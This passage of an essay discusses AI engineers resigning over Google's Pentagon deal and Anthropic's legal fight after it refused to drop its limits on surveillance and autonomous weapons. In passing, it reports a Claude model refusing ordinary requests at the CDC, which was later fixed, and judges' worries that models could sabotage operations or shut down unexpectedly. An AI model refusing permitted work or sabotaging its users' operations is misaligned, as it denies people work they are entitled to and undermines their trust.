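Turner left Google after it signed the deal he had campaigned to prevent. He writes that he couldn't in good conscience stay. He wasn't trying to stop the deal by leaving, since he had already concluded that the company could spare people like him. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. When he later published a long essay about what had happened, he was unemployed and had turned down an approach from OpenAI.

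*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports a second case from the same laboratory. Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military and arms manufacturers. In April, the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, she went on leave, combining sick days with holiday. She resigned in October.

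Turner objected to the lack of limits. If Google had adopted binding limits like those in his framework, it could have done a lot of business with the Pentagon without giving him this reason to leave. Better contract terms wouldn't answer Liguori's objections. She objected to military work itself, because she didn't want to work for a company that would help to kill people and feared technology that makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". She also wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer expected the general-purpose AI that companies are racing to build to benefit society.

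Turner's reason is closer to Ruth's than Liguori's is, because it separates acceptable military uses from unacceptable ones. But neither matches hers exactly. Turner's limits would allow a well-supervised strike in an unjust war, and Liguori's objection, as Biddle presents it, would also apply to work for a just war.

Liguori's case also shows that an engineer may have to give up very little to avoid contributing to wrongdoing. Software for power grids contributes almost nothing to a bombing campaign, so she could have argued that her work was innocent and stayed. Her resignation makes more sense as a protest and a refusal to belong to an organisation whose purposes she rejected. An engineer who builds targeting tools has a much stronger reason to stop, whether or not anyone hears about it.

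### What happened when Anthropic refused

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always included its two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and on weapons that attack without human involvement. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

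On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met the company's leaders and gave them three days to accept "all lawful uses" or face either the supply-chain-risk label or an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies put defence orders first. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the two threats contradict each other, because the company can't be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

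Hegseth chose the label. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act instead, the company would have been in something like a conscript's position. But an order to the company wouldn't have stopped its engineers from resigning, which conscripts can't do.

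Anthropic gave the court evidence that the measures the government took after its refusal would, if they took full effect, cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. But the government still wanted its products. The day after Hegseth formally approved the label, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Anthropic about new contract language and said the two sides were "very close". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, the company's new model. A supplier whose product is hard to replace can evidently refuse some terms and still have customers in the same government.

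The limits were weaker than the dispute might suggest, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Turner writes that the company's chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

### The Pentagon's case against suppliers' limits

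Hegseth argued that a company that sells to the armed forces shouldn't decide how they fight. The president and Congress answer to voters, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. At the meeting in February, he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

The Pentagon also made a practical argument to the appeals court, that neither the armed forces nor their contractors could depend on a company that might withdraw at any time because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander who has planned an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. Even a Lawfare article that criticised the government's legal case accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability.

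The democratic argument shows that a company shouldn't control the armed forces, but refusing to sell something for a particular use isn't control. If a printer won't print a government's leaflets, the government can go to another printer. The refusal becomes more like a veto when there is no other printer, or when the printer refuses only on the night before the election. An engineer or company that objects to a use should therefore say so before the customer depends on the product, and then help with the handover to another supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered the Pentagon this kind of help.

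The Pentagon's complaint about exceptions is stronger. One of its officials said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to its limits. Nobody in combat wants to wait for a software company's decision. A fixed limit is easier to plan around than a company's case-by-case decisions, even if those decisions would sometimes allow more.

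A promise of lawful use also restricts the Pentagon less than it implied, because the Pentagon itself decides what to treat as legal. Turner reminded his colleagues that the department had called it lawful to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela. Someone who doubts that those killings were justified has reason to doubt that the promise would prevent similar ones.

### Two rulings on two labels

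Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each label in a different court. Both sides agree that the labels are legally separate. Anthropic (2026) said so in its brief to the appeals court, and MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government has said the same.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin struck down the label that Hegseth had imposed under the older law, which covers sensitive military computer systems. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She found no evidence for the government's warning that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. The company couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. She also blocked Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to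 contractors.

Lin's ruling didn't oblige anyone to buy from Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she left it free to end its contracts by lawful means. In her view, though, the government may not try to ruin a company for saying why it refused the government's terms.

Two of three judges upheld the other label, which rests on a 2018 law on government supply-chain security, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the label was a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

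Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the broader bans. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington accepted that it was worried about military operations.

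They were also partly discussing different risks. Lin addressed the fear that Anthropic would interfere with a model, and the evidence against that was strong. The other risk is that a model might refuse a request because of how the company trained it. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before using a model, and the risk would exist even if the contract contained no limits.

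On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that, without a rehearing, American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the original panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words showed that it meant other kinds of threat. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

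The courts are deciding what the government may do to a company that refuses. Their ruling won't show whether Anthropic was right to refuse, but it will affect how many others refuse. While Google was still negotiating, Turner warned its lawyers that if the label stood, the government could threaten Google with the same treatment. He thinks fear of the administration partly explains why so few senior people in the field took a stand.

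### Whether refusal hands the work to less careful suppliers

Anthropic had called itself more cautious than its competitors, so a critic could say its refusal made things worse, because the Pentagon would instead get its AI from companies that worried less about how it was used.

The critic is right that the Pentagon found other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day of Hegseth's deadline. It said its contract protected the same two limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Google signed two months later on terms that Turner considers weaker still. The Pentagon eventually had agreements with eight technology companies, and an official said all of them supported the armed forces "for all lawful use cases".

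This is to be expected when a customer has many suppliers. Suppose eight companies could each provide what an army wants, and each is as likely to refuse as to accept. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight refuse is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. That chance would be higher if one refusal made others more likely. Turner thinks a joint stand by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have changed how the whole industry behaved. But the label discouraged refusal by showing the remaining companies what could happen to them if they refused.

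The critic has less reason to assume that a careful supplier would have made the work more careful by staying. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would have given up any say over how the Pentagon used Claude, and it already couldn't see those uses. Its caution could still have made the model more reliable, which matters if the alternative model makes more mistakes. But that caution couldn't have prevented the Pentagon from using a reliable model in a wrongful strike.

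Google is the closest available test of whether staying inside a company works. Hassabis has said he chose to build trust there so that he would be included when safety questions came up. He and a chief scientist who had publicly supported Anthropic were both at Google in April 2026, but the contract still contained no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. Outsiders can't see what the two argued for in private, and their presence may have prevented something worse, but Turner says the terms were already close to the weakest he could imagine.

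The objection is more persuasive when the person who stays would control something that matters, such as whether the model mistakes clinics for barracks. But if Ruth's manager wants her to make the model find more targets, a more careful engineer would mostly help the air force do the same thing more efficiently. Before staying for the sake of her influence, she should ask him which decisions she could change, and whether anyone in her position has ever changed one.
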